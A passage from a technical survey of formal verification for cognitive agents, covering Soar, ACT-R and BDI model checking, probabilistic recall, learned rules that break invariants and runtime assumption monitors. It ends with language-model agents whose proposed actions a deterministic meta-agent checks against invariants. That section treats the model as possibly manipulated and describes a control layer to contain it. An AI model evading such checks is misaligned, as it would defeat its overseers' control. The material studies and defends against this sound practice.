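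Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the handling of missing and late answers for future work. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, a later account of the project, adds a tool for analysing safety properties when components have faults.

### From a Soar rule to the model checker

The AGREE proof shows what the team does if the copilot satisfies its guarantees. To check the copilot itself, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker that handles integers and real numbers as well as finite sets of values.

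One of the copilot's rules proposes the takeoff operator if the state's name is "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. With shortened variable names, the translation is:

```
next(operator) = case
  step = run & name = takeoff & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
  TRUE : operator;
esac
```

The checker goes down the list and uses the first line whose condition is true. If the conditions for takeoff hold, the next operator is "takeoff". Otherwise the last line applies and the operator stays the same. The variable *step* alternates between choosing a rule and applying it, to imitate Soar's cycle.

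In Soar, the rule finds the throttle by following links from the state to the input data and from there to the flight data. The translator replaces this path with a single variable. This works for an aircraft with one throttle reading, but it would probably fail for Laird's program that builds a tower, because one rule there proposes a different operator for each of three blocks and a single variable cannot represent all three. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, a paper by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues on an earlier project, had already listed pointers and variables that get their values only at run time among the project's difficulties.

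The translation also simplifies Soar's preferences between operators. The translator recognises only two levels of priority, "with" and "without", and puts the cases with priority at the top of the list. If two operators on the same level are possible, the one that happens to come earlier in the list is always selected.

In the same situation, Soar would register an impasse and open a substate. If no rule in the substate resolved the impasse, the real copilot would be stuck while the translated one continued, and the model checker would report no fault. Letting nuXmv choose freely among all matching proposals would be safer, because the search would cover every order. The translator could also add a property that fails whenever two proposals tie, which would alert the programmer to the missing preference.

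### Fifty queries and nine findings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries for the unreliable sensor, where the longest execution took 67 steps, and 26 for the aborted landing, where the longest took 140.

They added a description of the aircraft, taken from the flight simulator, that related throttle to altitude and set the thresholds for sensor errors. Without it, nuXmv found runs in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and others in which a sensor failed but recovered before the copilot diagnosed the fault. The full-throttle runs are clearly false alarms, but the brief sensor failures seem realistic, since GPS reception can drop out briefly between tall buildings. Excluding them makes the result less useful.

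The whole process, including simulation and the comparison of the two formal accounts, produced nine findings:

| Kind of error | Finding |
|---|---|
| Copilot's design | It had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because another program handled the answer |
| Copilot's design | Its rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle exceeded its maximum of 1.0 |
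| Copilot's design | It ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
| Copilot's design | It never reset the signal to abort a landing after dealing with it |
| Copilot's design | It recommended a sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable |
| Translation | The translator included a Soar variable that only indicates whether the agent has started |
| Translation | It declared some variables as integers although the rules used them as real numbers |
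| Requirement on the copilot | Misplaced brackets affected the choice of the recommended sensor |
| Requirement on the pilot | The choice of a landing site came one step too late |

AGREE's proof about unreliable active sensors depends on the assumption that the copilot recommends only reliable sensors. The Soar program doesn't check this, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed the gap when they tried to match the architecture's requirements to properties of the agent. They propose deriving the agent systematically from the architecture in future to avoid such gaps.

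The simulation also showed that delays made the copilot repeat commands, because it could not yet see their effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore made it store each command until the command took effect.

### A wrong type that made false properties pass

Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable is an integer, a real number or a word, so the translator has to infer this from the rules. It inferred the wrong type for the air brake variable, and nuXmv then proved properties that should have failed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately.

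They do not explain the mechanism, but it was probably a contradiction. Suppose a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 and the translation declares the air brake as an integer. The next state would have to contain an integer equal to 0.5, which is impossible, so the run cannot continue. The model checker examines only infinite runs. If every run gets stuck in this way, no run can violate a property, so every property, even "the aircraft never takes off", passes vacuously.

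This kind of error is more dangerous than a false alarm, because the output looks like success. A simple precaution is to include a few obviously false properties in every batch and confirm that the checker rejects them. A programmer should also rerun these checks after every change to the rules, since one new rule can introduce a contradiction.

### Are the checked properties strong enough?

AGREE and nuXmv use different temporal logics. AGREE can refer to the previous value of a variable, which is awkward in nuXmv. The Soar program also had no variable for a recommended sensor, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues had developed it in parallel with the architecture. They therefore replaced some requirements with the closest property they could state in nuXmv. For the copilot's guarantee about the active sensor, this was

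(no replacement sensor) U (the pilot agrees ∧ the copilot is handling a sensor error)

They verified this property and acknowledge that it doesn't match the original requirement perfectly. In nuXmv, "until" is strong, so the formula is true of a run only if the pilot eventually agrees. Since the check passed, the pilot agreed at some point in every run the checker considered. The check therefore never covered a pilot who keeps disagreeing, although the requirement is about disagreement. The formula also doesn't restrict what happens after the pilot first agrees. If GPS failed, the pilot accepted lidar, and the copilot later switched to the inertial unit against the pilot's wishes, the property would still be true.

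A closer match is possible without referring to previous values. One can write a separate formula for each sensor, for example

G ((GPS is active ∧ X the pilot disagrees) → X GPS is active)

Here "disagrees" means the pilot rejects the copilot's report about GPS. Two more formulas of the same form cover lidar and the inertial unit. The check should also allow the pilot to answer either way at every opportunity.

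The other published patterns vary in quality. The invariant "the throttle never exceeds 1.0" is clear and strong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the pattern G (*p* → F *q*) to check that the copilot eventually marks GPS as unreliable after detecting an error. This pattern is also clear and strong, although it sets no deadline.

The paper describes F *q* as a reachability check, for instance that the aircraft can climb above an altitude of 10,000. But the formula is too strong for this purpose because it requires every run to get there. To find out whether some run can, one asks the checker to prove that the aircraft never climbs that high, and a counterexample is a run that does. If the published formula passes, the formal model may allow little more than one scripted flight.

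The pattern for emergencies, F (X *p* → *q*), is far too weak. In one example, *p* is "the counter is at most 5" and *q* is "the copilot uses lidar". Presumably, the copilot is meant to switch to lidar within five steps. But a copilot can satisfy the formula by missing the deadline, because *p* becomes false once the counter reaches 6. This is the same fault as in F (blocked → on the ramp). Moving the brackets so that X applies to the whole if-then statement doesn't help. The deadline should be an invariant, such as G (counter > 5 → lidar).

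Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 queries used each pattern, so the number of successful queries is weak evidence that the copilot is safe. The errors they found are better evidence that the method is useful, because those faults are real even if the other properties were weak.

### Other translations of Soar

Before they used nuXmv, Bhattacharyya and others had translated Soar into timed automata for Uppaal, the tool that Langenfeld and colleagues used for ACT-R. Each Soar rule becomes an automaton with two locations, "start" and "run". A scheduler repeatedly sends a signal that makes a rule fire if its conditions hold, until the agent reaches its goal. Unlike the nuXmv version, these automata have clocks, but the researchers still expressed many of the properties in steps. An early set of properties required the agent to start a checklist within a certain number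 of steps, check every item and finish within a given range of steps.

The main example was a copilot with 15 rules for a takeoff in which an engine may fail. The programmers had made the copilot count upwards so that its state kept changing, which avoided an impasse when nothing was happening. In the simulator, something always happened before the number grew large. Uppaal, which also covered long quiet periods, reported that the counter went out of range. The limit may come partly from Uppaal, whose integers stop at 32,767 by default. At ten counts a second, a copilot would reach that number in about 55 minutes. Still, the programmers had not noticed that the count had no upper limit.

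Some of the same researchers have since turned to the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus about humanlike architectures that is written in prose. Soar's *Publications* page lists *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2025) and two related papers from 2026. One covers compositional reasoning about systems that contain cognitive models, and the other covers translating Soar into PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

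The Common Model is attractive because one translator could serve both ACT-R and Soar. The translator's designers would have to decide what happens when two actions are equally good, because the Common Model leaves this open. If they copied the ordered list from the nuXmv translator, they would hide both Soar's impasses and ACT-R's random choices.

### A formal account of the user

The pilot's contract describes what a pilot ought to do. In *Justifying Usability Design Rules Based on a Formal Cognitive Model*, Curzon and Blandford (2005) argue that a formal account meant to reveal human errors must describe how people actually behave. They define a small cognitive architecture of a person using a machine, with a railway ticket machine as their running example.

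At each moment the simulated user follows the first of these instructions that applies:

1. If the interaction is over, do nothing more.
2. If you have already decided on a physical action, carry it out.
3. If the whole task is complete, stop.
4. Otherwise choose freely among the plausible actions.

The plausible actions come from a few psychological findings. The user may react to a prompt, such as a flashing light next to the coin slot. The user may also do something the task obviously requires, such as choosing a destination or paying, whenever the machine seems to allow it. Users may give up if they see nothing useful to do, and they may leave once they have achieved their goal, even if something remains to be done.

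The last possibility depends on the difference between a goal and a task. The goal is to have a ticket, but the task also includes undoing whatever the purchase disturbed, such as by taking back a credit card. Curzon and Blandford express this with an interaction invariant, a condition that is true at the start and must be true again at the end. For a simple ticket machine, the condition is that the user's money and tickets have the same total value as at the start. It is false while the machine holds the user's coins and becomes true again once the user has both the ticket and the change.

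Nothing in the definition describes an error. Errors arise when this user meets a badly designed machine:

| What the user does | Cause | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ticket and leaves the change | The goal is achieved | Let the task finish no later than the goal |
| Pays first, although the machine wants the destination first | Both actions are obviously necessary, in no fixed order | Make the interface permissive |
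| Gives up while the machine silently prints the ticket | There seems to be nothing useful to do | Give immediate feedback |
| Presses "off-peak" just as the button changes to "peak" | The user had already decided to press it | Do not change the interface under the user's feet |

Curzon and Blandford derive nine design rules, most of them by informal argument about the formal definition. They prove one rule with HOL, a proof assistant. That rule concerns the error of leaving before the task is complete, as when people forget their change or leave the original in a photocopier.

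The user leaves early only under instruction 4, and only if the goal is achieved. But the user reaches instruction 4 only if the task is incomplete, since otherwise instruction 3 would apply. So the error can occur only when the goal is achieved and the invariant is false. A machine designed so that the invariant is true whenever the goal is achieved prevents this error. A ticket machine can meet this condition by returning the change and the credit card before it releases the ticket, or by delivering everything together so that the user must take all of it or nothing.

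Curzon and Blandford added a signal that records when the user stops because the goal is achieved. The signal doesn't affect the user's behaviour, but it lets the theorem refer to the cause of the error. They then restated the design rule in terms of the machine, which is more useful to a designer, and proved that this version also excludes the error. The theorem doesn't cover other causes, so somebody who runs for a train may still leave the change behind.

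Under the same definition, a "take your change" light is not enough. The prompt adds one more plausible action to the user's choices but removes none, so the user can still leave without the change. Designers should instead make only correct actions possible at each point.

This conclusion depends on treating every plausible action alike. In practice a light may halve the number of people who forget their change, but the definition cannot express that improvement. Bolton, Riabova and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Transfer in Task-Based Human Reliability Analysis*, combine cognitive modelling with PRISM to calculate how likely an error is. Curzon and Blandford's user may also take any length of time over an action, so every machine that resets itself after a pause fails the analysis unless one adds an assumption about how quickly people respond.

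A user of this kind would be harder for the air-taxi copilot to work with than the pilot in the contract, who always answers one step after a report. Suppose the copilot reports that GPS is unreliable and the pilot decides to press "agree", but the display replaces the report with one about lidar before the pilot presses the button. The pilot has agreed to the wrong statement, and the copilot may switch sensors against the pilot's judgement. The requirement that the sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees is still met, because the system recorded an agreement. To prevent this mistake, the display would have to keep each report in place until the pilot has answered it.

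## Guarantees when memory is noisy, rules are learned or the environment is unknown

The checks on the air-taxi copilot covered an agent that never forgets, keeps its original rules and flies in surroundings the engineers described in advance. If an agent forgets, learns or meets something nobody described, a proof about the original agent may no longer apply. Probabilistic model checkers can already handle random memory failures, and run-time monitors can detect surroundings that violate an assumption. For learning, algorithms can quickly re-check simple plans, but Soar and BDI agents have little beyond partial safeguards and proposals.

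### How likely is recall?

The timed-automata analysis of the addition rules assumed perfect memory. Without that assumption, recall depends on the chunk's activation, and mainly on the part called base-level activation. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules* (2025) describes the quantities involved. If the agent has used a chunk *n* times, *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since the *j*th use, and *d* is the decay rate, then

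*B* = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + … + *t*ₙ⁻ᵈ)

Activation also includes a bonus for chunks related to what the agent is attending to. Leaving that bonus aside, the chance of recall depends on a threshold τ and a noise setting *s*, which *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks* (2013) also uses:

P(recall) = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − *B*) / *s*))

Suppose a child heard once, 100 seconds ago, that 4 follows 3. With *d* = 0.5, the activation is ln(100⁻⁰·⁵) = ln 0.1 = −2.303. With a threshold of −2 and a noise setting of 0.25, the exponent is 0.303 / 0.25 = 1.21, and the chance of recall is 1 / (1 + 3.35), or about 23%. If the child also heard the fact 10 seconds ago, the activation rises to ln(0.1 + 0.316) = −0.88 and the chance of recall rises to about 99%.

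These percentages depend heavily on the noise setting. The web page *Run ACT-R Simulation* recommends values between 0.2 and 0.8, although the default is no noise.

| Noise setting | Heard once, 100 s ago | Heard again 10 s ago |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 80% |

Engineers who borrow the formula can switch the noise off, and *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) mentions this option for its own version. Psychologists usually have to keep the noise because it represents real variation in what people remember.

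According to *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024), recall time is a constant plus a factor *F* multiplied by e⁻ᴬ, where *A* is the activation including noise. A deadline therefore works like a higher threshold. If *F* is one second and the constant is negligible, recall within five seconds requires an activation of at least −ln 5 = −1.61. The child has only a 6% chance of recalling the fact in time after hearing it once, and a 95% chance after hearing it again.

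Anyone who derives a result from these formulas must state which version they used. Whitehill found that some ACT-R publications use one decay rate throughout, while another gives each use of a chunk its own rate, so that a use soon after the previous one fades faster. As printed, the second formula raises a negative number to a fractional power, which would make the decay rate a complex number. Whitehill assumes this was a mistake and reverses the subtraction that produces the negative number.

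### From "will answer" to "how likely"

The addition rules need four successful recalls to work out 3 + 2, and no rule handles a failed recall. If each recall independently succeeds 99% of the time, the cognitive model answers in about 96% of runs. If each succeeds 23% of the time, it answers in about 0.3%. In both cases some runs never produce an answer, so it is more useful to calculate the probability of an answer than to check whether the agent always eventually answers.

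A Markov chain is a transition system in which every step has a probability, and these depend only on the present state. Suppose an agent needs one fact, recalls it 23% of the time, and after each failure either tries again or gives up, with equal chances. Let *x* be the probability that it eventually answers. Then

*x* = 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.5 × *x*

which gives *x* = 0.37. The model checker PRISM sets up and solves such equations for every state. Its users write requirements in a temporal logic with probabilities. For example, P≥0.95 [F answered] means that the agent eventually answers with a probability of at least 95%, and P=? [F answered] asks for the probability itself.

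If nobody knows how often the agent gives up, the modeller can leave that choice open, which makes the model a Markov decision process. Each state offers one or more choices, and each choice leads to the next states with fixed probabilities. PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of choosing, which here are 23% for an agent that gives up at once and 100% for one that never gives up.

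The 100% figure is right only if the chance of recall stays constant, and in ACT-R it doesn't. With the settings above, the odds of recalling a fact heard once are inversely proportional to the square of the elapsed time. If failed attempts don't refresh the memory, an agent that first tries after 100 seconds and then every ten seconds forever has about a 5% chance of never succeeding. A model that captures this must include the age of each memory in its state, which gives it infinitely many states. An analyst could instead divide the ages into bands and use the lowest chance of recall in each band. As long as successful recall never makes an answer less likely, PRISM would then give a lower bound on the real agent's probability of answering.

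### A BDI agent built for PRISM

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, designed an architecture whose programs a script can translate into PRISM. Their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) is a simplified version of Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak. In each cycle, LISA handles all new events and advances all active plans, whereas Jason takes one event and one intention. The only open choice in LISA is therefore which plan to adopt when several suit the same event. The state of a LISA agent consists of its beliefs, the latest changes to them and its position in each plan. The programmer specifies the probability of each percept and action result, and how many cycles each takes to appear.

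Izzo and colleagues prove that every LISA program with such probabilities is a Markov decision process, and that it is a Markov chain if no two plans have the same triggering condition. The second theorem needs a stronger assumption, and it holds if no two triggering conditions can be true together. Each condition combines an event with a test of the agent's beliefs, so different conditions can be true at once. For example, a delivery robot might have one plan for a blocked lift when the parcel is heavy and another when the parcel is urgent. Both plans apply if the parcel is heavy and urgent.

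Their example is an uncrewed vessel that searches an area of sea for mines. In heavy seas it stops and waits for instructions. If it has missed a spot, it may go back immediately or wait until the end of the mission. Izzo and colleagues asked for the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps:

| Version | States | Time to build | Time to answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
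| Choice left open (Markov decision process) | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | 0.6357 |
| Choice settled by extra conditions (Markov chain) | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |

The vessel therefore has at least a 63.57% chance of finishing in time, however it decides about missed spots, provided that the probabilities in the program are right. These look like round guesses, with a probability of 0.5 for heavy seas, 0.6 for the human operators telling a waiting vessel to continue, and 0.4 for them telling it to abort. The result has four digits because the arithmetic is exact, which doesn't mean that the probabilities are known that precisely.

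Once PRISM has built the Markov model, further queries take a couple of seconds. Izzo and colleagues suggest that the vessel could run such queries during the mission to find which available plan is most likely to succeed from its current state.

### An ACT-R driver

PRISM can also analyse an ACT-R model of a person. In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) turned an existing ACT-R driver model into a Markov chain. To keep the chain small, they calculated each lane change in advance and stored it as a single step. In one scenario, where the driver travels at 25 metres per second and is 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15 metres per second, PRISM calculated a 48.9% probability of a crash.

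They then added an assistance system that can suggest changing lane, staying in lane or slowing down, and can make small corrections to the steering and acceleration. The best strategy PRISM found for using these options reduced the probability of a crash to 24.2%.

The percentages describe the simulated driver, and real drivers surely don't crash in half of such situations. Eiras and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions about drivers against data. They partly blame memory decay for the high risk, but their Markov chain contains no memories. Its states record the stage of the driver's cycle, the car's position, lane, speed and acceleration, and the time. The randomness comes from misjudged distances and from formulas for how likely a driver is to change lane. Neither this study nor LISA calculates ACT-R's activation, so neither models forgetting, although PRISM could handle it.

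### A learned rule that breaks an invariant

Random recall changes which runs are likely but not the agent's rules, whereas learning changes the rules themselves. When a Soar agent reaches an impasse and works out what to do in a substate, Soar can summarise the reasoning in a new rule, so that next time the agent acts immediately. Soar's developers call this chunking.

Suppose a delivery robot must never take a lift with a hospital bed in it. At the lift door none of its ordinary rules tells it what to do, so Soar opens a substate with two rules:

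- If there is a bed in the lift, write "full" in the substate.
- If the lift goes to the parcel's floor and the substate doesn't contain "full", take the lift.

The second rule belongs to an operator that Soar selects only after the first rule has had the chance to fire. The robot therefore never takes a lift with a bed in it, and this invariant is easy to prove.

One morning the lift is empty and the robot takes it. Soar traces the decision back to the facts outside the substate that led to it, and builds a rule from them. According to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, Soar ignores a test for the absence of something in the substate, because it can't work out why the thing was absent. The learned rule is therefore:

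- If the lift goes to the parcel's floor, take the lift.

In the afternoon there is a bed in the lift. The learned rule fires at once, no impasse occurs, and the robot drives in. All the original rules are still there, but the invariant is false.

The manual lists other causes of faulty rules. By default, the rules Soar learns leave out the reasons for preferring one operator to another in a substate, even if the result was correct only because of those reasons. A rule based on facts the agent recalled from long-term memory can also remain after those facts change. If a result depended on a random choice, Soar detects this and doesn't add the rule.

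### Keeping the invariant

The most direct remedy is to check the agent again whenever it learns something. A search that includes a lift with a bed in it would find the fault immediately. But Soar adds a learned rule to memory as soon as it has built it, so the check would have to come between these two steps. According to the Soar manual, an arithmetic program learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 and only 8 in Soar 9.6, because the newer rules are much more general. The program would therefore need fewer checks in Soar 9.6, but each rule would apply to more untested situations.

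Another remedy is to restrict what the agent may learn. Learning is off by default in Soar, and a programmer can allow or forbid it in particular states. A filter can reject every rule whose derivation tested for the absence of something in a substate, which would block the rule about the lift. In some agents such tests are so common that the filter prevents all learning. Soar 9.6.0 had no other filter of this kind, so the other faults the manual lists need different precautions.

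Where possible, it is better to prove that no learnable rule can break the invariant. The programmer could drop the "full" label and have the second rule test directly that there is no bed in the lift. Soar keeps this test when it builds a new rule, because the test checks for the absence of a fact outside the substate. Every rule built from this one, and every rule built from those, therefore includes the condition "there is no bed in the lift". One proof then covers any amount of learning, provided that the software does what the manual describes. The proof covers only what the robot decides. A property that depends on timing would need its own proof, because a learned rule acts sooner than the reasoning it replaces.

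In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) works out in general which changes are safe for agents whose plans are finite transition systems. Each transition has a condition that determines when the agent may take it.

| Change to the plan | "*p* never happens" | "Whenever *p* happens, *q* eventually follows" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or narrow its condition | still true | still true |
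| Add a transition or widen its condition | check again | check again |
| Shift a condition from one transition to another existing one from the same state | still true | check again |

Removing a transition removes runs and creates none, so anything that was true of all runs remains true. A robot that learns to wait at a blocked lift instead of going to the ramp does nothing it couldn't do before, but it may now wait for ever. Soar's chunking adds rules, so it belongs in the second row.

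Even after a removal, as Gordon acknowledges, the learner must check that the plan is still of some use, because a plan with no runs left satisfies every property vacuously. The result also doesn't cover statements that something remains possible, since removing the ramp may remove the only way to deliver.

For changes that do need a check, Gordon developed algorithms that examine only the affected part of the plan. In tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than a full check. Gordon chose transition systems over sets of rules partly because rules interact in ways that make them very hard to verify, so these speedups probably wouldn't carry over to Soar.

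### BDI agents that repair their plans

A BDI agent may need to change its plans as its hardware wears out. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose a design for this, using a Mars rover as the example. The agent keeps a description of each action, including its preconditions and expected effects. If driving from one waypoint to the next repeatedly takes too long or uses too much energy, the agent marks that action's description as out of date. A planner then looks for a replacement for the action, such as another route. If it finds none, the agent learns a new description from experience, for instance that the drive now takes twice as long, and the planner patches the plans that use the action. The model checker AJPF then checks the agent again.

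Cardoso and others had already built a program that replaces faulty actions. Detecting persistent faults, learning new descriptions and linking both to AJPF were still plans when Stringer and colleagues wrote. The published monitoring procedure also needs correcting, because it compares an action's expected effects with the actual situation while the action is still under way and reports a failure if they differ. Read literally, it would report a drive to waypoint B as a failure at the start, because the rover isn't at B yet.

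The proposal also leaves open what the rover should do during the new check. Waiting is probably fine on Mars, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Stringer and colleagues advise against their approach where learning from failure is dangerous, as with drones, and suggest a controlled stop instead. They hope to find conditions under which a patched plan needs no new check, and Gordon's table would be a good place to start looking for them.

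### Environments that allow too much or too little

Even an agent that never learns can fail if its environment differs from the one assumed in the proof. A description of the environment that allows impossible events as well as the possible ones can cause false alarms, but if the agent passes, the result still holds in the real world. If the description leaves out events that do happen, the agent may pass the check and fail in use. A description can have both faults, and fixing one may cause the other. The air-taxi team's description of the aircraft removed impossible flights, but it also excluded brief GPS failures, which do seem possible.

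*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with a cruise control agent. The agent receives four yes-or-no percepts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. AJPF normally tries every combination of percepts, which here means 16 at each reading. If we assume that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, 12 combinations remain. Over five readings, this reduces the number of possible sequences from 1,048,576 to 248,832.

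If the program crashes when both percepts arrive together, it still passes the check with 12 combinations, because the check never tries that case. A real driver could then cause the crash by pressing both pedals.

(The program that Ferrando and colleagues print seems to handle this case. Its plan for the accelerator applies only if the driver isn't braking, while its plan for the brake ignores the accelerator. For this program the assumption would save time without hiding a fault, but one can be sure of that only after checking all 16 combinations.)

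### Monitoring the assumptions

Their remedy is to keep testing the assumption after the proof. The developer writes the assumption once, in a small language made for the purpose. A compiler turns it into a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. During the proof, AJPF generates only percepts that the formula allows. When the agent runs, a monitor compares the actual percepts with the same formula and reports the first one that doesn't fit. If this happens during testing, developers should correct the assumption and repeat the proof. After deployment, the report can trigger a failsafe.

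Using one formula for both purposes prevents a common mistake, where the monitor checks something slightly different from what the proof assumed. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) first demonstrated the method, using AJPF. A data collection of the same title (2018) contains two cruise-control agents, their environments and the results of the checks. The 2021 paper adds a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. These examples show that the method works from the written assumption through to the proof and the running monitor. The cruise control ran on a simulated motorway, so we can learn little from it about how often real drivers would violate the assumption.

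Monitoring is also useful for more than checking the assumptions of a proof. In a thesis on uncrewed aircraft and similar systems, Schirmer (2026) derives monitors from aviation safety documents and develops methods for analysing logs after a flight.

A monitor can only check what the sensors report. If the brake sensor is broken while both pedals are pressed, the monitor detects only one and raises no alarm. Detection may also come too late, since an unexpected combination of percepts may crash the agent's program as soon as it arrives. The monitor should therefore check each percept before the agent receives it. After a violation, the proof no longer covers the rest of the run, even if the driver releases one of the pedals a second later, because the agent may already be in a state that the checker never reached.

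A monitor of this kind can't refute a liveness assumption, such as that a blocked route eventually clears, unless the developer adds a deadline and repeats the proof with a clock. A single event can't refute an assumed probability either, but evidence against it can accumulate. If the mine-hunting vessel met heavy seas on nine or more of ten independent missions, the assumed probability of 0.5 would be doubtful, because there would be only about a 1% chance of this happening if the assumption were right.

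## Applying the methods to agents built on language models

Nearly all the agents discussed so far choose their actions by rules or plans that people can read. An agent built on a language model instead chooses them using text that the model generates. An ordinary program sends the model text describing the task, the available tools and what has happened so far. The model returns more text, which may name a tool to use, such as a payment system or a database. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model.

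The model's billions of learned parameters determine how likely each reply is, so in principle the agent is still a transition system. But they contain no readable preconditions, such as "pay only if the invoice is approved". The analyst therefore can't list the states in which two actions compete, as the confluence test does for ACT-R, or work out from the rules what the agent will never do.

### What carried over from older architectures

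The 2023 framework CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents) describes these agents in the vocabulary of older architectures, with memories, actions and a decision cycle. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a descriptive framework that doesn't enforce anything. The paper presents a rival system, but its point seems fair, because an agent can have a decision module whether it checks every payment or none.

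Like the Common Model of Cognition, CoALA has no operational semantics, so it does not define runs whose properties could be proved. The agent's builder has to specify which state follows each possible reply from the language model.

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined which mechanisms language agents have adopted from older cognitive architectures. They compared ten such architectures, including ACT-R, Soar and BDI, with eight general software frameworks for language agents and 42 more specialised systems. For each match, they recorded how the two mechanisms are related, from documented inheritance to mere resemblance. They separately recorded how deep the match goes, from a shared label to a mechanism that adjusts itself through experience.

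They found that language agents now have substantial versions of adaptive memory, recovery from failure, skill learning and resource scheduling, though developers often arrived at these independently. What is mostly missing is the connections between mechanisms. Fan and Lan list five combinations that they found in no current system:

- Activation that affects both how long recall takes and which action the agent chooses.
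- Specific kinds of impasse that open an isolated substate, whose solution the agent then stores for reuse.
- Competition for a small shared workspace, where the winning content goes to all components and the outcome affects what gets in next time.
- Intentions that persist until something triggers reconsideration, together with the power to change the method of reasoning in mid-task.
- Estimates of uncertainty that determine how much computation the agent uses, when it interrupts itself and when it stops.

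They dropped a sixth after finding a system that already had it. The scores record the deepest example found of each mechanism, so they don't show what a typical agent does. No second person has independently repeated the coding.

The review gives good reason not to transfer results between components just because they share a name. A searchable document store and ACT-R's factual memory both return past information, but if the store has no activation or decay, the recall probabilities calculated earlier don't apply to it. A language agent may also keep a list of intentions that the model may not follow. Results proved about single-minded BDI agents apply to such an agent only if the surrounding program makes the intentions persist.

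### Treating the model as an arbitrary proposer

The main strategy for proving something about a language agent is to assume that the model may return any reply, and to analyse only the surrounding program, which decides which replies take effect. The proof then still holds if somebody replaces the model or manipulates the text it reads. AJPF treats percepts the same way when it tries every combination of them.

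In a perspective paper, Xu and colleagues express this idea by calling the language model a "Probabilistic CPU" and placing it under a deterministic governor. They point out that most existing toolkits rely on developers to put checks in the right places, so one forgotten check can leave an action uncontrolled. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives definitions and proofs for an architecture called Agentic Redux.

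In this architecture each agent sees only its own slice of the system's state and can only propose actions. A central component, the meta-agent, sees the whole state and deals with one proposal at a time:

1. It works out the state that the proposed action would produce.
2. It checks this new state against a fixed list of invariants.
3. If they all hold, it adopts the new state. If one fails, it keeps the old state and either rejects the proposal or passes it to a person.
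4. It adds one entry to a log that nobody can edit.

The meta-agent is an ordinary function. Some systems instead use another language model to check whether a change is acceptable, so their guarantee is only as reliable as that model's checks.

Sterling's operational semantics works on triples ⟨*e*, *s*, ω⟩, where *e* is the program still to run, *s* is the current state with its log, and ω is a list of everything the program doesn't determine, such as the language models' replies, the results from tools and the order in which proposals arrive. Once ω is fixed, every step is determined. A theorem that holds for every ω therefore covers every possible reply and every order of proposals.

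### Two agents with one budget

In Sterling's example, a system may spend at most $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each agent sees only its own spending.

| Architecture | What happens | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act independently | A pays $45,000 while B pays $60,000 | $105,000 |
| Meta-agent, A's proposal arrives first | It approves A's payment, then rejects B's because the total would be $105,000 | $45,000 |
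| Meta-agent, B's proposal arrives first | It approves B's payment, then rejects A's for the same reason | $60,000 |

Database researchers call the failure in the first row write skew. Each payment is within the budget on its own, but neither agent can tell from its own slice whether the payment preserves the invariant. A more capable language model wouldn't solve this, because the agents would still lack the necessary information.

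The proof that the meta-agent prevents overspending is by induction. The invariant holds at the start because the system has spent nothing. Only an approval can change the state, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after checking that the resulting state would satisfy the invariant, so the invariant holds after every step.

Sterling designed the architecture for a messier version of this problem, billing for drug tests under an Arizona health programme. The programme pays for three detailed tests in 90 days if the patient has had no positive result for at least 90 days, but for only one every seven days after a recent positive. Suppose a patient with no positive result in the past 90 days has a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a detailed test to confirm it. The screening result moves the patient to the stricter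 seven-day rule, so the programme won't pay for a second detailed test three days after the first. An agent that still has the old record would treat the new test as covered. A meta-agent that sees both the laboratory's records and the billing records can catch this error.

### What the proof leaves open

Sterling's theorems establish that the invariants always hold and the log is complete, which is narrower than the abstract's claim that executions are guaranteed to be correct. The theorems still allow agent A to spend its $45,000 on software that nobody needs, after which the meta-agent will refuse B's urgent $60,000 repair. Two agents that never spend anything also satisfy the theorems. Sterling leaves liveness to a later paper, and notes that the system will enforce a badly chosen invariant as strictly as a good one. In an extended version, a person who decides the referred cases may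 also override the invariants.
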